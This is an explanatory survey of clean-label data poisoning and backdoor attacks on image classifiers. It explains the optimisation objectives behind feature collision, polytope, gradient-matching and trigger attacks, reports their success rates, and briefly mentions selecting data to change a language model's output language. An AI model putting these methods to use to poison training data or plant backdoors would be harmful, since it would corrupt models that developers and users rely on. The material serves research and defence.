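# Clean-label data poisoning: why correct labels do not make training data safe, and what provenance checks can add

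## What does a label audit check, and what is a clean-label attack?

Data poisoning means adding, altering or selecting training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. In a clean-label poisoning attack, every planted example has the label a competent reviewer would give it. The attack works through the content of the examples or the choice of which ones to include, so someone who checks the labels finds nothing to correct.

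Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that take an input and return one answer from a fixed list. A classifier learns from labeled examples rather than hand-written rules. Many poisoning experiments use CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images in ten classes, including airplanes, dogs, frogs and ships. Each image has a label, the name of what it shows. The training set consists of 50,000 images with their labels, and another 10,000 images are kept for testing. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the training labels as often as possible. The finished program, called the model, can then sort new images.

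A model of this sort learns about frogs only from its training set, so anyone who can change the training set can change the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes data poisoning as an adversary controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The subset can be small. An attacker who controls 50 of the company's 50,000 photographs has a poison rate of 0.1%.

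### What a reviewer checks

Each training example is a pair (x, y), where x is a photograph and y is its label. In a label audit, people or software check whether y is the correct label for x in each pair.

Larson and Leach (2026) carried out an unusually thorough label audit in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from litigation against US tobacco companies, and researchers use it to test software that sorts documents into sixteen categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés. Over about two years, seven student volunteers looked at every page and recorded "yes", "no" or "unsure" for whether it met the written criteria for its label. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong.

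Few organisations can afford that, so they usually let software choose which examples people check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a trained model to flag examples whose given label looked improbable compared with the model's prediction. They then showed each flagged example to five paid workers, who said whether it matched the given label, the predicted label, both or neither. The software flagged 275 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and the workers rejected the label on 54 of them. The workers also rejected the label on 2,916 of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, another standard photograph collection, or close to 6%.

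Both audits check, one example at a time, whether the label y fits the image x. The software learns from the other examples, but only to make that judgment. In training, however, the model's parameters depend on all 50,000 pairs together and on the order in which they are processed. An attacker who labels every planted image correctly passes both audits and can still choose the images freely. Neither audit checks who made a photograph, whether anyone retouched it, or why this frog was included instead of another.

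The tobacco documents show that a label audit can miss problems even with no attacker present. Litigation ID codes appear on 92% of the pages. Larson and Leach built a classifier that received only features of those codes, and it put 69% of the documents in the right category. When they removed the codes, a leading model lost 11 points of accuracy. A label audit would not catch this, because a résumé with a code stamped on it is still correctly labeled as a résumé. Finding the codes required a separate detector, and it took another method to find that about 35% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

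The right label can also be ambiguous. When several annotators judged the same sample of pages, their agreement was substantial but well short of perfect (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is complete agreement). Under the written criteria, nearly a third of the pages filed as letters had faulty labels, and many of those pages were memos. Whether a label is clean therefore depends on the reviewer and the criteria, and an attacker can exploit that ambiguity.

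### Three ways to tamper with an example

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, divide poisoning attacks by which part of the pair the attacker manipulates. In a label-only attack the photographs stay as they are and the labels change: the attacker renames fifty dogs "frog". In a label-feature attack both change, as when the attacker pastes a small square into the corner of fifty dog photographs and also renames them "frog". In a feature-only attack the attacker alters the pixels of fifty frogs and leaves the label "frog" in place. ("Features" here just means the content of the input.)

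Clean-label attacks that alter images are feature-only attacks. Label-only and label-feature attacks are normally dirty-label attacks, in which the planted examples carry the wrong labels that a label audit looks for. When Zeng and colleagues showed professional annotators an image with its label and asked whether the image was clean and consistent with the label, the annotators caught most of the wrong labels but missed most of the feature-only poisons. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, also separates label-flipping from clean-label attacks. It calls clean-label attacks stealthier because they pass inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.

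The term "clean-label" comes from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which applied it to planted examples that "appear to be labeled correctly according to an expert observer". NIST instead defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker controls some training examples but not their labels, a restriction it calls the "label limit". The two definitions usually cover the same attacks, but only the first covers an attacker who could have written any label and chose the correct one to get past an audit. An auditor has to go by whether the label appears correct, because the auditor can see the label but not what the attacker could have done.

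*A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) classifies attacks differently. It has separate categories for label flipping, watermarking and clean-label attacks, and puts the *Poison Frogs!* paper under watermarking because the stronger version of its attack blends a faint copy of one image into others. By the definition used here, that is still a clean-label attack, provided the label fits what a reviewer sees.

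### Clean labels on untouched images

A correctly labeled sample can still be poisoned. The frog image has a correct label, but the attacker altered its pixels, and anyone with the original photograph could find the tampering by comparing the two files. Selection-only poisoning leaves no such tampering to find, because the attacker only chooses which genuine examples go into training, or in what order.

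*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can poison a model using only genuine images. Training normally runs through the images in small random batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each batch. The attacker tampers with the software that supplies the batches so that it picks genuine images whose combined effect on the parameters resembles that of a poisoned batch. The aim was to make a network give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appeared in an image. On CIFAR-10, this worked 99% of the time with ordinary altered training images. With only genuine images, it worked 91% of the time (±13 points) for an attacker with access to the model and 68% (±19) for one without.

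Cruder damage is easier to cause, and Shumailov and colleagues cut another network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to 31% or less by rearranging which images shared a batch. Checking all 50,000 images and their labels would have found nothing wrong in either case. But this attacker has to be inside the victim's training system, which Shumailov and colleagues describe as one of the strongest assumptions in the field. An attacker who chooses a subset of the data in advance needs less access. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) got a language model to answer in Spanish by training it on a chosen part of a dataset that contained no Spanish.

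### One chosen error, or a backdoor

Many early attacks tried to make the classifier inaccurate overall. These attacks are easy to notice, because the company will test its model on photographs kept out of training and see the poor score. Clean-label research mostly concerns two goals that are harder to notice.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen input without altering that input. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's message, but can add to the filter's training data by sending emails to people inside the organisation that uses it. For the photograph classifier, the target might be one picture of an airplane that the attacker wants classified as a frog. The model still classifies every other airplane as an airplane, so its test score barely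 changes.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In 2017 Gu and colleagues built BadNets, which NIST lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack. They added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch on it. A backdoor lets the attacker cause far more than one error, but the attacker must be able to put the trigger into the input when the classifier is used.

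Classifiers readily learn such associations, even accidental ones. RVL-CDIP contains 494 pages with the phrase "image not available" in their text, 375 of which are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 such pages in the test set as "advertisement", including 11 that had other labels.

Because the goals differ, attack success rates for targeted and backdoor attacks are not directly comparable. Both rates are the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a targeted attack, each attempt usually involves a new set of poisons, a new round of training and one image to check. For a backdoor, researchers typically train one poisoned model, add the trigger to test images from other classes, and count how many the model assigns to the attacker's class.

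### What the attacker knows and controls

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system they attack. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. The attacker in *Poison Frogs!* is gray-box: Shafahi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. They justify this assumption by noting that many developers retrain the same few public networks for their own purposes, so an attacker can download the same starting network. Qiu found few pure black-box attacks when surveying the field; most attackers without access to the victim's model trained a substitute and crafted the poisons against that.

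The attacker is usually assumed to have less control. They can get some examples into the training set, but someone else labels them. NIST points out that this happens in antivirus work, where anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or some other outside process then supply the label. For photographs, an attacker could post images on the web and wait for a data-collection program to pick them up. The company's own staff would label the frog "frog", and would do so again if they relabeled everything from scratch.

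### Where the idea came from

Correct labels had failed to protect a learning system well before neural networks became the main concern. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song studied programs that learn to recognise internet worms from samples of worm traffic. An earlier attack had fed such a program harmless traffic mislabelled as worm traffic, which a more accurate labeller would have stopped. Accurate labelling does not stop their "delusive" adversary, who supplies real, correctly labelled worms padded with irrelevant strings of bytes. The program learns the padding as part of the worm's signature, so it misses later copies without the padding. They estimate that a worm could then infect 33% of vulnerable machines, when the defence could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%.

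Attacks on image classifiers came later. One from 2012 worked on a simple handwritten-digit classifier, but only with visible changes to the images. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, gave what they believed to be the first demonstration on an accurate neural network with invisible changes. Their classifier, trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, got 591 of 600 test images right. For 335 of those 591 (57%), they found a single training image that they could invisibly alter to make the classifier get the test image wrong. Altering ten training images per target worked for all but one. The setting favoured the attacker because only the network's last layer was retrained and the training set was small.

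Shafahi and colleagues named the clean-label attack the following year and explained why it matters that the attacker cannot control the labels. An attacker who does control them can easily carry out a targeted attack by adding a copy of the target to the training set with the wrong label, which the model then memorises. Most earlier work assumed some control over labels, so it did not cover cases where a reviewer labels each example by its appearance.

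Turner, Tsipras and Mądry then extended clean-label poisoning to backdoors in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*. They first tested how well the original BadNets method would survive a simple filter. They trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it over a training set containing 100 poisoned images, and inspected by eye the 300 images whose labels it rated least plausible. More than 20 of the poisoned images were among them, plainly mislabelled. A random sample of 300 from a set of 50,000 would contain, on average, fewer than one. The filter missed most of the poisoned images, but twenty obviously mislabelled images with the same odd mark are enough to start an investigation.

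Turner and colleagues then tried putting the trigger only on images that already belonged to the attacker's target class, so that every label stayed correct. The attack nearly stopped working, and even at 25% poisoning, only one of the ten classes gave a success rate above 50%. The network could recognise those images from their ordinary content without relying on the trigger. They therefore made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger.

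## How can correctly labelled images change what a classifier learns?

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, and the last layer uses the numbers it receives to choose a label. Those numbers give the image a position in what researchers call feature space. Photographs of two frogs usually end up close together there, even when they have hardly a pixel in common. But the mapping is irregular, and a change too small for a person to notice can move an image a long way. An attacker can therefore alter a photograph so that a reviewer looking at its pixels still labels it correctly, but its position in feature space, which is all the last layer uses, is close to images of a different class.

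Suppose a classifier gives every new image the label of the closest training example in feature space. The attacker's target is a photograph of an airplane. The closest training airplane is at a distance of 1.0 from it, and every other class is farther away, so the classifier labels the target "airplane". The attacker then adds a photograph of a frog, correctly labelled "frog", with tiny pixel changes that put it at a distance of 0.2 from the target. The frog is now the closest example, so the classifier labels the target "frog", even though every training label is correct and the target has not changed. Labels for other airplanes stay the same unless those airplanes are also closer to the new frog than to any training airplane, so test accuracy barely changes.

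Most image networks classify an image by scoring each class rather than by looking up neighbours. The last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the features, and the network picks the class with the highest score. This divides feature space into regions with flat boundaries. Training moves the boundaries, and if the earlier layers are trained too, it also moves the images within feature space. The difficulty of an attack therefore depends heavily on how much of the network the victim trains. Some victims fine-tune a downloaded, already trained network by retraining only its last layer, while others adjust every layer. Training from scratch, which starts from random parameters, is much harder to attack than fine-tuning.

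### Colliding with the target

The attack in *Poison Frogs!* applies the idea of the toy case to a real network. Shafahi and colleagues start from an innocent image b of the class they want the model to answer with, and look for the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target and f(x) is the position of x in feature space. The first term is small when the poison is close to the target in feature space. The second is small when the poison's pixels are close to those of the innocent image, so that a reviewer still labels it "frog". The number β sets the second term's weight. Researchers call the result a feature collision.

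Before retraining, the network would classify this poison as an airplane. The training set labels it a frog, so retraining shifts the boundary until the poison falls on the frog side. The target lies close to the poison, so it usually crosses over too. Retraining doesn't correct this, because the target isn't in the training set.

Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on a network that already had good features, retraining only the last layer to tell dogs from fish. They added one poisoned image to 1,800 clean ones, making up about 0.06% of the training set. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. On average, the decision boundary turned by 23 degrees, while accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

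The attack achieved that perfect score largely because the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% is not generally possible when a victim adapts an already trained network in this way.

A single poison image failed when every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network was retrained from already trained parameters. The decision boundary barely moved, but the early layers changed until the poison was back among the frogs in feature space, while the target stayed with the airplanes. The poison depends on a flaw in the network's features, and training on the poison with its correct label repairs that flaw.

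To get around this, they blended a copy of the target into each poison at 30% opacity, and made 50 poisons from different innocent images. The network had trouble finding features that separated the target from all of them. With these 50 poisons, which made up 0.1% of the training set, the network classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. For airplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% on randomly chosen targets and 70% on the airplanes the network had been least sure of. This time the target moved to the poisons' class in feature space, while the boundary stayed where it was.

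The faint copy makes it less certain that the label is still clean. Shafahi and colleagues judged that a reviewer would often miss the copy at 30% opacity but notice it at 50%.

### Surrounding the target

A feature collision holds in one network's feature space. If the attacker builds the poison on one network and the victim uses another, the frog may no longer be near the airplane in the victim's feature space. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that trying to collide in many networks at once often puts visible parts of the target into the poison, because the poison has to match hundreds or thousands of feature values in each network. In one of the paper's examples, almost a whole fish appeared in a picture of a hook.

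Their alternative is to surround the target with several poisons, none of which needs to be close to it. Suppose the feature space has two dimensions. The target is at (0, 0), the nearest example of its own class is at (0, 1), and two poisons labelled "ship" are at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). A nearest-neighbour classifier would classify the target correctly, since the poisons are three times as far away as the own-class example. But a linear classifier that classifies both poisons as "ship" must also classify the target as "ship". It chooses "ship" wherever that class's score is higher than every other class's, and each of those comparisons holds on one side of a flat boundary. The region where they all hold is therefore convex, which means it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and the target is on the segment between the two poisons.

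With more poisons the line becomes a solid shape with flat faces, called a convex polytope. Zhu and colleagues proved the result in both directions. If the target lies inside the shape, every linear classifier that gives the poisons their correct label gives the target that label too. If the target lies outside, some linear classifier can label the poisons correctly without pulling the target along. The attack therefore looks for poisons p₁ to p_k, each within a small pixel distance of an innocent image, that minimise

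‖f(t) − (c₁f(p₁) + … + c_k f(p_k))‖² / ‖f(t)‖²

summed over a set of substitute networks. The weights c are never negative and add up to 1, so the expression in brackets is always a point inside the shape. The search may choose different weights for each network, so the target only has to end up somewhere inside.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with five poisoned ship images in a fine-tuning set of 500, a poison rate of 1%. They built the poisons using 18 substitute networks of six designs and targeted 50 frog images. When only the last layer was retrained, feature collision never had a success rate above 50% on any victim network, while the polytope attack's rate was close to or above 50% on most of them. When every layer was retrained, surrounding the target only in the final feature space almost never worked. Surrounding it at several depths raised the success rate above 60%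 on the designs the attacker had used as substitutes. GoogLeNet, which has a very different design, remained hard to attack.

The polytope objective reaches zero once the target is just inside the shape, so the search stops there. The target therefore tends to stay near the edge, where a small difference between the attacker's network and the victim's can put it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixes all the weights at 1/k, so the search moves the average of the poisons toward the target, which keeps the target near the middle.

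On the same 500-image CIFAR-10 task, this raised average success by about 7 points when the victim retrained only the last layer and by almost 27 points when it retrained every layer. It was also much faster, because the search no longer had to find the weights. To check that centring explained the higher success, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights. The attack generally worked more often when the weights were more even, which is good evidence for their explanation.

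The attacker had an advantage in these experiments because the substitute networks were trained on the same images as the victim's original network. When Aghakhani and colleagues removed all overlap between the two training sets, the success rates of both polytope attacks fell to between 20% and 25%, and centring made hardly any difference.

### Planning for the training run

Feature collision and the polytope attacks rest on a guess about what will make training go wrong. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, wrote down what the attacker actually wants and tried to optimise that. There are two problems, one inside the other:

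- The victim's problem: given the clean images and the poisons, find the parameters that minimise the ordinary training error.
- The attacker's problem: choose the poisons so that the parameters the victim arrives at give the target the attacker's label.

To solve the second problem, the attacker needs to know how a small change to a poison would alter the result of the first. For a large network, an exact answer would require tracing each pixel's effect through the whole training run, which would take far too much computation. Huang and colleagues looked only two training steps ahead. They inserted the poisons, trained for two steps, checked whether the network's prediction for the target had moved towards the label the attacker wanted, and adjusted the poisons' pixels accordingly.

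Poisons built on one network at one point in its training didn't work on other networks. Training runs differ in their random starting parameters and in the order of the images, and the attacker knows neither. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarted each from new random parameters.

Huang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 for both kinds of training. On a fine-tuned network, about 25 poisons among 50,000 images (0.05%) were enough for 100% success, without a faint copy of the target in the poisons. The larger advance was on networks trained from scratch, where they reported the first successful clean-label attack. At a poison rate of 1%, success ranged from 40% to 90%, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision had 0% success in the same test at every poison rate. Success dropped quickly below 1%,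 though a single altered dog image occasionally worked.

Training on these poisons pushed the target across the boundary even though, in feature space, they lay neither on top of the target nor among the images of its class. The toy case is therefore only one way correctly labelled examples can mislead a network, and a defender who searches for frog images whose features lie among those of airplanes is checking for only one kind of attack.

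Huang and colleagues also used the same method to stop a classifier from recognising a target bird image as a bird, by poisoning other bird images. This worked every time, but at a poison rate of 10%. People might similarly submit altered photographs of themselves so that a face-recognition system later fails to identify them.

### Imitating the effect of a wrong label

MetaPoison required a lot of computation. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) achieved a similar result with less. If the attacker could add a mislabelled copy of the target to the training set, that image would contribute a gradient at each training step. A gradient lists how changing each parameter in the network would affect the error, and training uses it to decide which way to move the parameters. *Witches' Brew* made correctly labelled images whose combined gradient points in the same direction as the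 mislabelled copy's, so the parameters change much as they would if that copy were in the training set.

The attack minimises

1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

where g_target is the gradient that the target would produce with the attacker's label, and g_poison is the sum of the gradients that the poisons produce with their own correct labels. The cosine is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. It ignores their lengths, which vary too much during training to match.

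Poisons can together push a network's parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled target would, even if none does so alone. For example, in a network with only two parameters, the mislabelled target might push them in the direction (0, 1). If one poison pushes in the direction (1, 1) and another in the direction (−1, 1), each is 45 degrees off, but they add up to (0, 2), which is the direction the attacker wants.

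Geiping and colleagues also proved that if the two gradients keep pointing broadly the same way and the training steps are small enough, every step the victim takes to reduce the ordinary training error also reduces the attacker's error. The proof doesn't show that the gradients stay aligned during training. The attack aligns them for one set of trained parameters, but the victim starts from random ones and passes through many others. In their experiment, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data, but not on the clean data.

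On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network trained from scratch and a poison rate of 1%, the method succeeded 90% of the time, against 42.5% for MetaPoison. In the same framework, the bullseye objective succeeded 3.75% of the time and feature collision 1.25%. On a shallower network, with larger pixel changes, their success rates rose to 79% and 53%. Both objectives can apparently work against a network trained from scratch when it has only a few layers.

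Because the method needed less computation, Geiping and colleagues could attack ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. When they poisoned 0.05% of the images, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on a network trained from scratch. Making the poisons took less than four hours of GPU time, while they estimated that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days.

### Getting a network to learn a trigger

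A backdoor attacker must instead make the network connect a trigger with a class, strongly enough that the trigger overrides the other features in images of other classes. Turner and colleagues first tried adding a plain trigger to correctly labelled images, but this failed. Training changes parameters to reduce error, and once a network confidently classifies an image as "airplane" from the wings and the sky, learning the trigger, a small square in the corner, can reduce what little error remains only slightly.

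With a dirty-label poison, by contrast, a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". The square is the only part of the picture that predicts this label, so the network has to use it.

Turner and colleagues wanted to make the model rely on the trigger without using wrong labels, so they made the images' real content less useful. One method used an image generator to shift each picture part of the way towards another class, for instance a frog slightly towards a horse. The other made small pixel changes chosen to increase the error of a separate, already trained network. Both methods then added the trigger and kept the original label. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), a later version of the work, describes the trigger as the easier thing for the model to learn.

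The pixel changes worked better than the generator. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that the generator's images are smoothed and contain weak evidence for any other class, so a network can classify them by giving the trigger only a little weight. The pixel changes add strong evidence for some other class, so to reach the correct label, the network has to rely on the trigger enough to outweigh that evidence. The trigger must also outweigh strong evidence for another class later, when someone puts it on a picture of a dog. An experiment with random noise supported this explanation. A little noise in the poisons helped the attack, but a lot hurt it, presumably because it left no evidence for another class.

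Turner and colleagues trained all the networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. With airplanes as the attacker's class and 75 poisoned images, the attack's success rate rose from nearly 0% to over 70%. Those images made up 1.5% of the airplanes, which is how the paper reports poison rates, but only 0.15% of the whole training set. The 70% figure is for the medium and large pixel changes. The medium ones occasionally made an image look mislabelled, and the largest caused obvious distortion. For most of their other experiments, Turner and colleagues chose a weaker setting that left the labels plausible. The weaker setting still beat the plain trigger on almost every class, except at the lowest poison rate of 20 images.

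Later attacks were designed to achieve more with fewer poisoned images. In selective poisoning, the attacker applies the same reasoning to the choice of images, adding the trigger to ones that are already hard to learn instead of making easy ones hard. Adding the trigger still alters the images, whereas selection-only poisoning does not. Another attack, Narcissus, improves the trigger. The attacker trains a substitute network and uses it to search for one pattern that can be added to any image.

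In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the faint pattern that would stand out most from the normal variation among natural images, without using the substitute network. A pattern that resembles this variation, such as a gradual change in brightness, does not stand out. They measured how much a pattern stands out with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the pattern and Σ describes how pixel values vary together across natural images. This value is large when the pattern changes pixels in combinations that are rare in natural images.

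An attacker without data doesn't know Σ. Yang and colleagues replaced it with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. The measure then becomes the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, plus a term for the overall strength of the pattern. Both are largest when every pixel is at the opposite extreme from the pixels above, below and beside it, which produces a checkerboard. The attacker can work this out without any training images, and then needs only some images of the chosen class to put the pattern on.

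The networks in the main tests were trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisons (0.04% of the training set) gave a success rate of 95.7%, and even one poison gave 74%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, 50 poisons (0.1%) gave 96.4%. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, 520 poisons (0.4%) gave only 83.8%. Those 520 poisons made up 40% of the images in the attacker's class, so an attacker would have to supply a large part of the victim's data for that class.

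Under the same limits on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured 0.5% for Narcissus and 0.6% for Turner's attack. The older methods achieve little with 20 faint poisons, but these results don't measure what they can do with their own settings. Narcissus did somewhat better on the other collections, with 11% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on the ImageNet classes.

Checkerboard leaves the content of the images as easy to learn as before. This is consistent with Turner's explanation if what matters is how easy the trigger is to learn compared with the content. Turner made the content harder to learn, and Yang made the trigger easier. But standing out from natural variation can't fully explain why a trigger works. Yang and colleagues also computed a pattern from the real statistics of CIFAR-10 and let it use colour freely. By their own measure, it should stand out at least as much as a pattern restricted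 to brightness, yet it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 93% for the brightness-only version and 0.6% for random noise.

### How well the results held up

By 2020 researchers had each tested their own attacks in their own way, so nobody could really compare the success rates. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2021) repeated four of the original experiments, then changed the conditions and found that most of the attacks were fragile.

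Many developers randomly shift and mirror images during training, a practice called data augmentation, so the network rarely sees exactly the pixels that the attacker prepared. The original tests of feature collision and the convex polytope attack did not include this. With augmentation and a more common training procedure, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of the polytope attack fell from 88% to 19%. Both rates were below 20% when the victim's network had a different design from the attacker's. Feature collision also depended on the exact photograph. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image, the attack worked only 7% of the time, which would make it unreliable for an attacker who wants a camera to miss a real car.

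Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticised the experiments. Some papers had used only one pair of classes, although success varied a lot between pairs. Others claimed to study networks adapted to new data, but used the same data for both training stages. Some of the images described as clean were not, including a poisoned image of a cat that was unrecognisable. The poison rate is also a poor basis for comparing attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% and changed the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent pattern.

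Six attacks then went through the same test, with random targets, a 1% poison rate and pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255. In the fine-tuning test, the victim retrained only the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, using features learned on CIFAR-100. Hidden trigger is a backdoor version of feature collision, in which the poisons are close in feature space to images with the trigger on them. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent.

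| Attack | Repeat of original experiment | Fine-tuned, network known to attacker | Fine-tuned, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26 |
| Turner's backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden trigger | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

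Bullseye polytope was clearly the most successful attack when the attacker knew the network, but its success rate fell to 8.5% on unknown networks, slightly below that of hidden trigger. Only gradient matching had much effect on networks trained from scratch. On TinyImageNet, a larger collection, bullseye polytope instead beat gradient matching from scratch, by 44% to 32%. Each of those two rates comes from 25 trials, so the difference is three successful attacks.

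Attackers could fix some of these weaknesses. Geiping and colleagues found that augmentation with random shifts and mirroring cut their attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. Applying the same kind of augmentation while making the poisons raised it to 91%. In their own run of the common test, poisons built on one network design worked 45% of the time on that design, but only 8% of the time on one of the others. Building them on six networks of three designs raised the 8% figure to 35% and the average to 41%. This is progress on unknown networks, though the attacker still had to include the victim's design among the six.

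Aghakhani and colleagues, working at about the same time as the benchmark's creators, reduced the dependence on a single photograph by aiming their poisons at the average of several pictures of the same car from different angles. Using five pictures instead of one, with the number of poisons still at five, raised the success rate on unused angles by over 16 percentage points to almost 50%. The victim in this test retrained only the last layer. For backdoors, Turner and colleagues had already noticed that cropping and mirroring can hide a trigger placed in one corner, and they recovered the lost success by placing it in all four.

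Yang and colleagues tested Checkerboard under more varied conditions than the early papers had. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 93% of the time, averaged over the ten classes an attacker could choose. They also took three large networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned every layer on the set of 100 ImageNet classes, with the same 520 poisons in one class. The attack succeeded between 79% and 85% of the time on these networks. When networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisons, the success rate was between 89% and 99% for four networks of the usual type for images, but only 50% and 36% for two transformers, a newer design. Using 100 poisons raised the transformer rates to 76% and 54%. The pattern is also easy to damage because it is so fine. Strongly blurring the images reduced success on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero, although a coarser pattern and five times as many poisons restored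 more than half of it.

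## Is this a weakness of neural networks or of learning from correct data in general?

The attacks on image classifiers exploit particular properties of neural networks, such as their irregular feature spaces. But learning theorists have found that many much simpler learners, with no feature space, are just as easy to mislead, even when their training data is perfectly labelled.

In standard learning theory, the training examples are independent random draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed), and the classifier's later inputs come from the same distribution. This assumption is why a simple rule that gets thousands of random examples right will probably get most future ones right too. An attacker who adds examples breaks the assumption even if every label is correct, because the attacker chooses them deliberately and may look at the rest of the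 training set first.

The learner chooses its rule from a fixed collection, called a class. The most basic method, empirical risk minimisation, is to choose a rule that makes as few mistakes as possible on the training set. If the class contains a perfect rule, the method allows any rule that makes no training mistakes. Usually many rules qualify, and the method doesn't specify which to choose.

The amount of data a learner needs depends on how flexible its class of rules is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose each rule labels one interval of the number line positive and everything else negative. These rules can give two points any of the four possible labellings, but they can't label three points positive, negative, positive from left to right, so the VC dimension is 2. If a class has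 VC dimension d and the learner sees n random examples, every rule in the class that fits all the examples very probably has an error rate of at most a constant times (d/n) log(n/d).

### Two ways to fit the same points

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) uses intervals to show how correct data can mislead. Suppose every number from 0 to 1 is negative, and the training set contains 0.2, 0.4 and 0.75, all correctly labelled. An interval rule can call any gap between these points positive without contradicting the data. A learner that always picks the longest gap would label everything between 0.4 and 0.75 positive. Picking the longest gap is strange, but it produces no mistakes on the training set, so it counts as empirical risk minimisation.

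Suppose an attacker wants the learner to get 0.3 wrong. The attacker adds 0.1, 0.575 and 0.875, all correctly labelled negative. Each new point cuts one of the other gaps in half, leaving no half longer than 0.175. The gap between 0.2 and 0.4 is now the longest, so the learner labels 0.3 positive.

If future inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, this attack makes the classifier more accurate, reducing its error rate from 35% to 20%. More negative examples can only divide the gaps further, so in this setting no attack can raise the overall error rate. But the attacker controls where the remaining errors fall. A larger training set doesn't prevent this. With 10,000 random examples, the longest gap would typically cover about a thousandth of the line, but the attacker could still move the error to any number not already in the training set.

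Blum and colleagues compare this with a learner that picks the shortest interval containing all the positive examples, or no interval if there are none. With the data above, it labels everything negative, and adding correctly labelled examples cannot change that. If the numbers from 0.3 to 0.7 were positive and the learner had seen positives at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6, it would label 0.35 to 0.6 positive and miss a little at each end. Another correctly labelled positive could only extend the interval towards the true one, and another correctly labelled negative would change nothing. Both learners use the same class and make no training mistakes, and they differ only in how they choose among the rules that fit.

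### Counting the inputs an attacker can reach

Blum and colleagues measure this kind of weakness by the attackable rate, which is the probability that an attacker could make the learner get a random test input wrong by adding correctly labelled examples to the training set. The attacker knows the true rule, the training set and the test input, and can add any number of examples but can't change or remove the existing ones. The attackable rate can't be lower than the ordinary error rate, since the attacker can choose to add nothing. In the example, it is 100% for the longest-gap learner. For the shortest-interval learner, it equals the error rate, which shrinks roughly as 1/n.

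Some classes of rules are safe no matter which rule the learner picks from those that fit the data. For example, if every rule in the class labels all numbers from some threshold upwards as positive, the rules that fit the data can differ only between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. That region shrinks as data accumulates, and correctly labelled additions can shrink it further but never widen it.

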